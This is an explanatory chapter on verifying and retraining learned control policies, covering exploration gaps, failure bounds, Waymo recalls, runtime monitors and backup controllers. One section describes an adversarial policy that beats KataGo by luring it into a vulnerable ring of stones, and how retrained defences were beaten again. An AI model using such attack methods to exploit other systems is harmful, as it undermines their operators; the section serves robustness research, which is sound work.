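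Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics also object to comparing driverless cars with the average human-driven car, which may be old or have a distracted driver. They argue that the comparison mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Infobae also cites Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who argues that overall safety figures can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases and minor incidents. Streetsblog USA points out that crash counts leave out dangers such as driverless cars passing school buses or blocking emergency vehicles. IIHS says that other companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

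The comparison also depends on which human drivers are chosen. City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?* discusses a report that compared Waymo with New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars. Waymo had 3 crashes with a death or serious injury in 220 million miles, and the New York vehicles had 16 in 1.75 billion. Waymo's rate was about 50 per cent higher, but the confidence intervals overlapped. The New York rate is also less than a twentieth of the human rate that Waymo uses, so the two sources probably define serious crashes differently.

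Waymo's cars have still been in too few fatal crashes to show whether their fatality rate is better or worse than average. City Journal reports two fatal crashes in Waymo's 220 million miles, neither of which killed anyone riding in the Waymo. That is 0.9 per 100 million miles, close to the national average of 1.09, but with only two crashes the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 3.3. The true rate could therefore be several times lower than average or several times higher, although data on injury crashes, which are much more common, make the second unlikely.

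All of these figures measure more than a learned control policy. A driverless car combines trained networks with hand-written rules, maps, several kinds of sensors and separate safety checks, and Waymo's crash rates apply to the whole vehicle. The rates also combine many software versions, some of them years old. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026. Over that distance, average human drivers would have about ten crashes with a serious injury, so three months of driving is enough to reveal whether a new version is as dangerous as they are. But they would have only about 0.5 fatal crashes on average, so a new version that was twice as deadly would still have about a one-in-three chance of going three months without one.

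## Finding what training left unexplored

The racing car's networks were not trained with lost laser rays, and the shuttle's policy was not trained on wet rails. Both conditions are exploration gaps, parts of the state space that a policy visited rarely or never during training. Longer training often doesn't close these gaps, because the training process itself creates them.

### How gaps arise

In reinforcement learning, a policy's actions determine which states it meets next, so the policy produces its own training data. The shuttle's training draws starting speeds evenly from 0 to 2 metres per second, but nearly every run passes through the low speeds on its way to a stop, and only the fastest starts include the high ones. Over 5-second runs under f, the shuttle spends 95 per cent of its time at or below 1 metre per second and only 0.2 per cent above 1.8.

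Optimizing for reward narrows the training data further. For example, a delivery robot might be able to reach its goal through either of two corridors, one a few seconds faster. It tries both early in training, but the faster corridor earns more reward, so training makes that choice more likely until the robot takes it in perhaps 999 runs out of 1,000. Most of its experience in the slow corridor then comes from when it still drove badly, and later weight updates can erase what it learned there. If a trolley blocks the fast corridor, the robot has to use the one where it has hardly practised.

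Simulators also leave gaps in training. They omit whatever nobody programmed, and many end a run at the first violation. If a shuttle simulator ends the run at the 3-metre mark, the policy gets no training in braking beyond it, where people may be standing.

### Why rare events teach so little

Some dangerous states do occur in training, but too seldom to change the policy, as Liu and Feng (2022) explain in *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles*. Training adjusts each weight according to a gradient, an estimate of how a small change in that weight would affect the average reward. This estimate is an average over many sampled situations, so a few dangerous ones have little effect on it.

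Suppose one situation in a million is dangerous, and each dangerous sample contributes +1 to the gradient of some weight. Each ordinary sample contributes +1 or −1 at random, so the ordinary samples average zero and the true gradient is one millionth. With n samples, the random error is about 1/√n, which falls to the size of the true gradient only after 10¹² samples. If we could replace every ordinary contribution with exactly zero, the error would be about 0.001/√n and would fall to that size after a million samples.

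Liu and Feng prove in general that if a share ρ of the samples carries all the information, averaging over every sample gives at least 1/ρ times the variance of an average that sets the uninformative samples to zero. The proof assumes that contributions are about as large in ordinary situations as in dangerous ones. They expect this assumption to be most accurate early in training, when the weights are still nearly random.

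Feng and colleagues applied this idea by deleting the uneventful moments from their traffic simulations. The hard part is deciding which moments to keep. Liu and Feng point out that crashes alone are not enough, because the policy must also learn from near misses.

### State distributions and density ratios

The *state distribution* describes how often a policy meets each state in a given environment. For runs of T steps, it is

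d(s) = (1/T) × [P(s₀ = s) + P(s₁ = s) + … + P(s_{T−1} = s)]

where s₀, s₁ and so on are the states at successive steps. In other words, d(s) is the expected share of time that the policy spends in state s. The *density ratio* between two environments is d_new(s)/d_old(s), which tells an engineer how much more often the policy meets s in the new environment than in the old one.

On the shuttle's real route, suppose every stop begins at 2 metres per second. The policy and the plant are the same as in training, but the speeds are not:

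| Speed (m/s) | Share of time in training | Share of time on the route | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 95% | 80% | 0.84 |
| 1 to 1.8 | 4.8% | 16% | 3.3 |
| 1.8 to 2 | 0.2% | 4% | 20 |

If the shuttle ever starts a stop at 2.1 metres per second, the ratio there is infinite, because training never included that speed.

Engineers can also compare the probabilities of whole runs in the two environments. This ratio is the same kind of weight that importance sampling uses. It leads to a bound on failure in the new environment:

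P_new(failure) ≤ R × P_old(failure)

Here R is the largest density ratio of any run. Each failing run is at most R times as likely in the new environment as in the old one, so the total probability of failure is also at most R times as high.

Another bound needs only one environment:

P(failure) ≤ P(failure without entering the gap) + P(entering the gap)

The bound holds because every failing run either enters the gap or doesn't. It covers the worst case, in which the policy fails whenever it enters the gap.

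### One in a million

Wet leaves on the rails illustrate both bounds. Suppose the shuttle's simulator puts leaves on the rails with probability one in a million in each episode, where an episode is a single stop, and training runs for a million episodes. The probability that no episode includes leaves is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 37 per cent. If leaves do appear, there is an 87 per cent chance that they appear in only one or two episodes.

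The engineer then runs 300 tests in the same simulator. The probability that at least one includes leaves is about 0.03 per cent. The policy passes all 300, so by the calculation in the previous section she can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than 1 per cent of episodes in the simulator.

In autumn, the shuttle moves to a route lined with trees, where leaves cover the rails at one stop in 100. If nothing else differs, runs with leaves are 10,000 times as likely as before, so R is 10,000. Multiplying 1 per cent by 10,000 gives a bound of 100, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the engineer learns almost nothing about the new route from the old result. Getting back to a 1 per cent bound this way would take about 3 million clean episodes in the simulator, compared with 300 clean stops on the new route itself.

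The gap bound works better here. Without leaves the two environments are identical, so failures without leaves are still below 1 per cent. Leaves add at most another 1 per cent, which keeps the total below 2 per cent. This works only because the engineer knows that leaves are the only difference between the environments and how often they occur. A limit of 2 per cent is still far too high for a fleet of 100 shuttles making 20,000 stops a day. If the policy always overshoots on leaves, the fleet will overshoot 200 times a day, compared with once every 50 days at the simulator's rate.

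### Why a gap weakens a proof

Test results depend on which states the tests happen to meet, but a proof covers every state in its range, including states that the policy never met in training. It may therefore seem that verification is immune to exploration gaps. It isn't, partly because training never corrected the policy's behaviour in the gap, so the property may well be false there. Here is a network that agrees with f at every speed from 0 to 2 metres per second:

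h(v) = max(0, v) − max(0, v − 1) − 0.5 × max(0, v − 2)

At training speeds the third unit outputs zero, and changing its weights slightly has no effect on the braking rate. The gradient is therefore zero, and training leaves those weights at their random starting values. Any training score is the same for h and f. But at 3 metres per second h brakes at only 0.5, and at 4 it doesn't brake at all. If the engineer tries to prove that the shuttle never brakes less at a higher speed, for speeds up to 4, the verifier will find a counterexample.

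This result reveals the gap in training. The engineer can retrain the policy at higher speeds or restrict the operating domain to 2 metres per second. Restricting the domain makes the proof succeed but leaves the fault in the network.

The assumptions behind a safety proof often come from the same data as the policy. If an engineer measured a train's brakes only on dry days, the proof will cover brakes that deliver 90 to 100 per cent of the commanded braking, and the training, the plant model and the operating domain will all omit wet rails. The proof also relies on the plant model in conditions where no measurements were taken, although a model fitted to data is only a guess there.

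People also tend to write properties for failures they have already seen or can imagine. The steel-mill researchers did not formulate the property that would have caught the stall until after a program had stalled on an unfamiliar job. If a kind of failure never occurs in training or early tests, probably nobody will write the property that forbids it.

### Measuring coverage

The simplest coverage measure divides the state space into cells and counts how many the policy visited. This works for the shuttle's speed, but not for a quadrotor. Dividing each of its twelve state variables into ten parts gives 10¹² cells, and a million episodes of 50 decisions each can visit at most 0.005 per cent of them. Most of the unvisited cells are probably unreachable or irrelevant, but the percentage doesn't show which ones matter.

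A better measure estimates how likely the next episode is to enter a cell that no episode has visited. The estimate is the number of episodes that entered a cell no other episode entered, divided by the total number of episodes. If 30 out of 10,000 did so, the probability is about 0.3 per cent. This works because any of the 10,000 could equally well have come last, and if one of those 30 had, it would have entered a cell that no earlier episode had visited. I. J. Good published the idea in 1953, crediting Alan Turing. The result can serve as P(entering the gap) in the bound above, but only for the environment that produced the episodes.

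When there are too many variables to divide the input space into cells, engineers can train several networks on the same data and compare their outputs. The outputs tend to be similar where training data was plentiful and to differ where it was sparse. Differences are only an indirect sign of a gap, since networks trained on the same data can also produce the same wrong output.

### Searching where the data are thin

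*Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) combines such a measure with formal verification. The method groups similar states from recorded runs of a policy into clusters, then builds a graph with an arrow wherever the policy moved from one cluster to another, labelled with how often that happened. The model checker Storm then checks whether the policy is likely enough to reach its goal without entering an unsafe cluster.

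Storm's calculation is rigorous, but the graph contains only what the recordings contain. If a dangerous transition happens once in 1,000 visits to a cluster, and the recordings include 500 visits, there is a 61 per cent chance that the graph lacks the transition. Storm will then treat it as impossible. For this reason Le and colleagues treat a result of "no violation" as inconclusive and follow it with a search:

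1. Start from the recorded states with the highest estimated risk.
2. Compare the outputs of five networks to judge whether the data cover the current state well.
3. If they do, change the state slightly, in the direction where the policy's predictions of its own reward are least accurate.
4. Let the policy act, and record a violation if the estimated risk exceeds a threshold.

On two navigation tasks and a simulated insulin-dosing task, the model checker Storm found between 5 and 11 violations per task. The search, limited to 100 episodes, found 94 violations in one navigation task and 86 in the other. After the researchers added a fallback policy that takes over when the estimated risk is high, Storm found no violations in the navigation tasks, but the search still found 63 and 57.

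Some of the 94 violations may be harmless or impossible to reach, because the search counts a violation whenever a learned risk estimate crosses a threshold, and the search also alters states as it goes. The risk estimate itself comes from sampled transitions and could be wrong in a gap. Le and colleagues prove that their method rarely misses a violation, but the proof assumes that the risk estimate is accurate for every state and action, which is hard to justify where there are no data.

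The results also depend on how the method builds its graph. In the dosing task, the graph gave the same action as the policy in only 37 per cent of clusters. When the researchers built the graphs with a standard clustering method instead, Storm found two violations in one task and none in the others.

The number of violations can also be a misleading measure of a search. In the dosing task, a rival method that looks only for high risk found 100 violations, more than Le and colleagues' method, but mostly in situations similar to those in the recorded data. Its violations were on average 5.8 from the data, compared with more than 49 for Le and colleagues' method, on a scale that accounts for how spread out the data are.

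### Retraining on the uncertain region

Once engineers know where a gap is, they can start training episodes there. In the leaves example, starting one episode in ten on wet leaves would give the policy 100,000 practice stops instead of about one in a million episodes. For gaps that nobody has identified, the software has to choose the starting states.

Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, use barrier certificates to find what training left unexplored. The certificates are probabilistic because they come from 1,000 recorded runs, not from a plant model. A neural network first compresses each camera image of the simulation into a short list of numbers. The method draws two boundaries in this compressed space, a strict one around states that look safe and a looser one around states that might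 be safe. States between the boundaries are uncertain, and training continues from starting states that led to them or to similar states.

They tested the method on CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, and Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. After 100,000 episodes of ordinary training, they ran another 100,000 episodes in several different ways and estimated a range for the probability that a run breaks the safety constraint:

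| Second half of training | Ant | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| None (range after the first half) | 0.11 to 0.41 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| More ordinary training | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.21 to 0.43 |
| Random noise added to the plant | 0.12 to 0.51 | 0.12 to 0.51 |
| Adversarial training with rising difficulty | 0.09 to 0.24 | 0.10 to 0.19 |
| Starts chosen with the barrier certificates | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.10 to 0.15 |

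Doubling ordinary training hardly helped, and random noise widened the range in both tasks. Targeted training narrowed it by more than two thirds. Even so, the best Ant policy may still fail in 18 per cent of runs, a rate too high for any safety-critical application.

The ranges are probably too optimistic as well. With two adjustable parameters and no violations in 1,000 runs, the formula that Prashant and Easwaran use puts the failure probability below 0.5 per cent at 99.9 per cent confidence, but the theorem behind it supports only 0.9 per cent. They also assume that runs in deployment follow the same distribution as the sampled runs. If some runs are six times as likely in deployment, the limit of 0.18 becomes 1.08, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The compressing network learned from states that the policy had already met, so it is likely to be better at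 filling gaps between familiar states than at producing something new, such as ice.

### Retraining where the policy failed

A simpler approach starts some training episodes near past violations. Marzari, Donti and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, record the state just before each violation and draw a small box around it. Later episodes start inside one of these boxes with probability ε and anywhere else with probability 1 − ε. The value of ε falls during training so that the policy doesn't specialise in these regions.

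The researchers tried this with 50 training runs for each method and task. With one common algorithm that already penalises violations, the share of training steps that broke the limit changed as follows:

| Task | Ordinary restarts | Restarts near violations |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopping robot, speed limit | 57% | 4% |
| Two-legged running robot, speed limit | 33% | 0% |
| Power network, no overloads | 44% | 59% |
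| Robot navigation, no collisions | 46% | 44% |

Results on the power network got worse, perhaps because restarting when the grid is already unstable makes further violations likely. These figures describe behaviour during training, but by the end of it all the penalised policies in the study met their limits.

For the navigation task, the researchers used a formal verification tool to measure how much of three boxes was unsafe. Policies that had restarted near violations had smaller unsafe shares in 10 of 12 comparisons. In the hardest box, one algorithm's unsafe share fell from 0.59 to 0.22 per cent. But the three boxes came from the restart method's own training runs, so the comparison shows that the method helps in places where the policy practised. It doesn't measure gaps elsewhere, and the method can't create a box around a failure that never happened.

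Software testing offers a way to find bad states without waiting for a violation. In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues compare pairs of states in which one is easier than the other. For the shuttle, starting at 1.5 metres per second is easier than starting at 2. If the policy repeatedly does worse from the easier start, it must be making a mistake there, and testers can detect this without knowing the best possible behaviour. They looked for such mistakes at intervals during training and started up to half of the episodes from the states where they found them.

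Across six simulated tasks, retraining policies on their mistakes clearly reduced the number of mistakes in two, slightly reduced it in two others, and gave mixed results in the last two. A possible explanation is that on hard tasks, a policy trained on its mistakes quickly forgets how to handle ordinary starts, so it goes back and forth without improving. It can also overfit when there are few mistakes to train on. A retrained policy therefore needs its old proofs and tests again, as well as new ones for the situations its original training missed.

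### The ring that beat a superhuman Go program

The best test of whether retraining closes a gap comes from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it also looks ahead at many possible positions, called visits. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program purely to beat KataGo. Training this attacker took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo, and the attacker won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a superhuman setting.

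The attacker plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. Searching further ahead helps only a little. With a search of 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games.

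Such rings are rare in games between strong players and in KataGo's games against itself. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness. One of the team, a Go expert, then learned the attack from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time. Years of successful use gave little evidence about these positions because ordinary opponents almost never created them. In terms of the bounds above, the attacker is a new environment with a very large density ratio.

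From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with rings. Against the May 2023 version, the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo was limited to 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits by using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. They examined later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more of these positions. They put a KataGo network through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and the defender trained against it. They also trained a new Go program with a transformer, a different type of network, to find out whether KataGo's original network type was to blame. After each defence they trained new attackers:

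| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training positions, to December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Extra training positions, to May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

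The "gift" was a new weakness in which KataGo needlessly lets the attacker take two stones, expecting to capture one back, even though a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network has an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. But the rule rarely changes which move is best, so training did little to make the network use that input, much as the shuttle's training never adjusted the third unit of h.

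The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the fourth row won only 4 per cent of games when the defender used 4,096 visits. Each retrained defender also learned to beat the attacker it had trained against, usually in more than 95 per cent of games. But this skill didn't carry over to rings of a different size or shape, which human players find no harder to handle. Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore unusual positions.

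These win rates show that a policy can pass every test on the states used to repair it and still fail on close variants. They don't predict how often a vehicle would fail, because weather and traffic don't search for a policy's weaknesses as an attacker does. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defender against them, so an engineer retraining a policy on its gaps should expect to use most of the computing to find those gaps.

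## Moving a checked policy to a new operating environment

Suppose the shuttle's owner wants to run the same vehicle, with the same policy, at a hospital on a hill. The track runs downhill and levels out just before the crossing, so the shuttle can be travelling at 3 metres per second when the stop signal arrives. The policy brakes at 1 metre per second squared at every speed above 1 metre per second. Slowing from 3 to 1 takes 4 metres and the rest of the stop takes 1, so the shuttle needs 5 metres to stop but has only 3. The earlier checks were correct, but the proof covered speeds only up to 2 metres per second, and no test had gone above that.

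An engineer can discover this on paper before the shuttle moves:

1. Compare the old and new operating domains item by item.
2. List the assumptions behind each piece of evidence, and sort the evidence into still valid, valid if someone rechecks an assumption, and void.
3. Recheck the doubtful assumptions.
4. Redo the void proofs, then the void tests, with simulation before hardware.

### Comparing the two domains

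| Item | First site | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Speed when the signal arrives | Up to 2 m/s | Up to 3 m/s |
| Gradient | Level | Downhill, then level |
| Brakes | Cool | Warm after the descent |
| Radio link for the stop signal | Measured | Unknown |
| Passengers | Commuters | Patients, some unsteady on their feet |
| Onboard computer and policy | | Unchanged |

The written domain can omit conditions that matter at the new site. The shuttle's specification has assumptions about speed, signal delay, brakes and the speed sensor, but none about gradient, because the first site was level. To find such omissions, the engineer can go through the plant model and ask what else could act on the vehicle at the new site. The shuttle's model includes only the brakes, so she should also consider slopes and strong tailwinds. She can check the training simulator's settings in the same way.

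### Sorting the evidence

Evidence from the original checks is still valid if the move affects none of the assumptions behind it. If the move might have broken an assumption, someone has to recheck that assumption. If the move certainly broke one, the evidence that depends on it is no longer valid.

| Evidence from the first site | Assumption at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Timing test of the onboard computer | Same computer and policy | Still valid |
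| Test that the doors stay locked while the wheels turn | Same doors and wheels | Still valid |
| Brake measurements | Brakes are cool | Recheck after a descent |
| Calibration of the speed sensor | Accurate above 2 m/s too | Recheck |
| Measured signal delay | Equally good radio link | Recheck |
| Choice of 1.5 m/s² as a comfortable limit | Passengers are commuters | Recheck with patients and staff |
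| Proof of the braking limit | Speeds up to 2 m/s | Void |
| Proof of the 3-metre limit | Speeds up to 2 m/s | Void |
| Check of the 5-second requirement | Speeds up to 2 m/s | Void |
| 60,000 clean simulated stops | Starts up to 2 m/s | Void |
| 300 clean stops on the track | Starts up to 2 m/s | Void |

Void evidence no longer supports a claim at the new site, but the claim may still be true. The clean stops can't give even a weak bound there, because the density ratio is infinite for speeds that occur at the new site but never occurred at the first.

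### Redoing the checks

The rechecks come first because the new proofs rely on their results. For example, if the warm brakes deliver only 80 per cent of the commanded braking, a proof that assumes 84 per cent does not apply.

The proofs come next because a counterexample can save weeks of testing. For speeds from 0 to 3 metres per second, the verifier again proves that the policy never brakes harder than 1.5 metres per second squared. It finds the 5-metre stop as a counterexample to the 3-metre limit. The policy meets the 5-second requirement by 0.004 seconds with perfect brakes, but fails it with brakes at 95 per cent, when it takes about 5.3 seconds.

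Retraining will not shorten the stopping distance enough, because with brakes at 95 per cent the shuttle needs 3.16 metres even under the hardest permitted braking. The engineer has to change something other than the policy. She could move the signal to give the shuttle 6 metres to stop, which would again let it tolerate brakes down to about 83 per cent. That change requires a new time limit, new proofs and new tests starting at 3 metres per second. The ground must also be level for the whole stop, because even on a gentle slope the policy would let the shuttle keep creeping forever.

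Alternatively, a separate speed limiter can hold the shuttle to 2 metres per second downhill. The old proofs and clean stops then apply again, provided the rechecks pass. The limiter needs its own proof and hill tests, but it is much simpler than a policy.

### School buses, floods and freeways

The best-documented moves of this kind involve Waymo's driverless cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, publishes the manufacturer's report on every recall.

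In one case the software changed rather than the place. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 Waymo cars. Their software already had a feature that moves a car along if it is blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The software then wrongly classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing lights as blocking it, and they drove past. Waymo updated all the cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

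Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after the software updates. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations came after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

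On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected the water, slowed down and drove in. That day, Waymo barred its cars from driving when and where there was a high risk of flooding on faster roads, while it worked on a permanent fix.

Waymo's clearest change of operating domain was its move onto freeways. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that the company began running robotaxis on California freeways in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began resuming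 freeway service on 25 June.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered another freeway construction zone, and the next day one tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from state freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the November incidents came despite an earlier restriction and corrective action. Waymo stopped freeway service nationwide and filed a recall. It was still working on the recall remedy on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

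| Case | Requirement | Model | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, 2025 | At fault: staying stopped did not take priority over clearing the way | New predictions exposed the conflict | Unknown |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Probably at fault: the car slowed for water when it should have stopped | Unknown | Unknown |
| Phoenix closures, April 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Probably at fault: the cars did not recognise the closures |
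| Bay Area closures, May 2026 | Possibly at fault: the cars put avoiding other hazards first | Unknown | Possibly at fault: the cars may not have recognised the zone |
| Bay Area closure, November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

For the May closures, Waymo's explanation was wrong priorities "and/or" failure to recognise the zone, so outsiders cannot tell which it was. All three recall reports leave the cause field empty, so the table relies on their descriptions of the defect and the remedy. The reports cover the whole driving system and do not show whether a trained network or a hand-written rule failed. None lists a new city as the cause. An engineer sorting evidence should therefore treat a software release like a change of site, because both can break assumptions behind earlier tests.

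### Releasing in stages

Repeated checks can still miss problems, so operators usually expand in stages. In a new city, Waymo starts with closed-course trials, then tests in phases on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). California approved rules in April 2026 that require manufacturers to test with a safety driver and then without one before they apply to deploy. Each phase takes at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*).

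Driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash is weak evidence of a low crash rate. At the human rate that Waymo uses for comparison, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, an average driver has an 83 per cent chance of covering that distance without one. A car with ten times that crash rate still has a 15 per cent chance.

The stronger argument for stages is that they limit the harm from whatever the checks missed. Suppose the policy overshoots once in 1,000 stops at the hospital. The fleet of 100 shuttles would overshoot 20 times a day. A single shuttle would overshoot about once in five days, and the engineers could stop it after the first overshoot.

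A rollout stage can reveal only faults that its conditions trigger. Waymo deployed its August 2025 release broadly in mid-September, and the first known school-bus event came on 22 September, so any smaller rollout before then had not exposed the fault. An engineer should end a stage only when the shuttle has encountered each condition that differs from the old site, such as warm brakes and unsteady passengers, however many stops that takes.

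### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Software can also check during operation whether the current situation resembles the training data. The simplest detector for the shuttle raises an alarm when the speed exceeds 2 metres per second. It catches every fast arrival at the hospital but never detects wet rails, because the policy receives only the speed, and a reading of 1.5 metres per second is the same on wet rails as on dry ones.

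A better detector compares the speed after some braking with the speed that the plant model predicts. Suppose wet rails reduce the braking from 1 to 0.7 metres per second squared, and each speed reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Over one second of braking from 2 metres per second, the shuttle loses 0.7 metres per second instead of 1.0. The alarm sounds if the loss falls short of the prediction by more than a chosen threshold:

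| Braking time before the check | Threshold (m/s) | Wet stops missed | False alarms on dry stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.075 | 14% | 14% |
| 1 s | 0.15 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 1 s | 0.22 | 13% | 0.1% |

With the middle setting, each shuttle has about three false alarms a day. The last setting cuts this to one every five days, but misses one wet stop in eight. Waiting longer would reduce both false alarms and missed wet stops, but after one second on wet rails the shuttle has already rolled 1.65 metres. If the rails allow a deceleration of no more than 0.7 m/s², it will stop after a total of 2.86 metres, with 14 centimetres to spare.

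Camera images contain thousands of numbers, so detectors of unfamiliar images usually measure how far a compressed version of the image lies from the training data, or how much several networks disagree. Researchers often set the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar inputs pass, then report what share of unfamiliar inputs also pass. In a controller that makes ten decisions a second, this threshold would cause a false alarm every two seconds on average. A practical threshold has to be more lenient, so the detector misses a larger share of unfamiliar inputs than the published figure. The miss rate also depends on the test inputs, so a detector that catches 99 per cent of snow scenes may still miss smoke.

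A policy's own confidence is not a reliable replacement for a detector. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before its opponent captured its ring of stones. Detection also helps only if the system responds correctly. The Waymo car detected the flood and still drove into it.

### Rechecking a property during operation

A runtime monitor can recheck the specification itself. At each decision, the shuttle's monitor could add the distance travelled since the signal to the distance the policy still needs to stop, and raise an alarm if the total exceeds 3 metres. At the hospital, this alarm would sound as soon as the signal arrived, which is too late. A useful monitor continuously checks whether the shuttle could stop within 3 metres if the signal came now. On level track, its alarm would sound above 2.23 metres per second, early enough for the shuttle to slow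 down.

Most policies have no formula for the stopping distance, so the monitor has to compute a reachable set, often within a fraction of a second. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025), Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett train policies for which a fast, rough method is enough. At every training step, they bound the reachable set with linear formulas and penalize its volume. They compared two policies that steered a simple wheeled vehicle in almost the same way, and the computed bounds were much tighter for the one trained with the heavier penalty.

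Their experiments are numerical, with known equations for the plant. A monitor with the wrong equations would repeat the error at every step. If the shuttle's monitor uses equations for level track, it will underestimate the stopping distance all the way down the hill.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

*Run-time assurance* adds a second controller that can act when the first would break a limit. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) distinguish systems that adjust the policy's commands slightly, systems that switch to a planned manoeuvre and then back to the policy, and latched systems that keep control until some condition is met.

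The switching condition depends on what would happen if the backup took over now. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, define it with these terms:

- h(x) ≥ 0 means that state x is within the limits.
- φ(t, x) is the state after t seconds if the backup controls the system from x.
- h_b(x) ≥ 0 means that x is in a smaller safe region, which the system never leaves while the backup is in control.

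The safety value of x is then

H(x) = min{ h_b(φ(T, x)), the smallest h(φ(t, x)) for t from 0 to T }

If H(x) ≥ 0, the backup can keep the system within the limits for T seconds and bring it into the smaller safe region by then. In a switching system, the monitor predicts the next state x′ under the policy's action. If H(x′) ≥ 0, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup takes over from x, where H is still at least zero. If the system starts with H ≥ 0 and the model is correct, the system always stays within the limits.

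The shuttle that coasts for a second before braking has a backup that commands a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, of which the brakes deliver at least 1.25. From speed v, the backup therefore stops the shuttle within v²/2.5 metres, and H is the distance left to the mark minus this stopping distance. At 2 metres per second, the backup needs 1.6 metres, and the shuttle coasts 0.2 metres between decisions. After 0.6 seconds, 1.8 metres remain, so one more step of coasting would leave exactly enough room to stop. After 0.7 seconds, another step would leave only 1.4 metres, so the backup takes over and stops the shuttle by the 3-metre mark.

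Singletary and colleagues blend the two controllers instead of switching between them. The backup's share of the command is λ = e^(−βH), where β is a chosen constant, so the share rises to 1 as H falls to zero. With β = 5 and H = 0.2, the backup's share is 37 per cent, so the shuttle brakes at 0.55 if the policy commands no braking.

### Tests on a fighter jet

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified to test experimental flight software. In December 2022, AI agents flew it in simulated combat with a safety pilot aboard. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from simulation. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the aircraft confines experiments to part of its normal flight envelope. If the experimental controller breaks certain limits, *safety trips* turn it off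 and restore ordinary F-16 handling.

The trips don't depend on the agent's weights, so the evidence for them remains valid when the agent changes. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports that the team could update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose passes, with the aircraft coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

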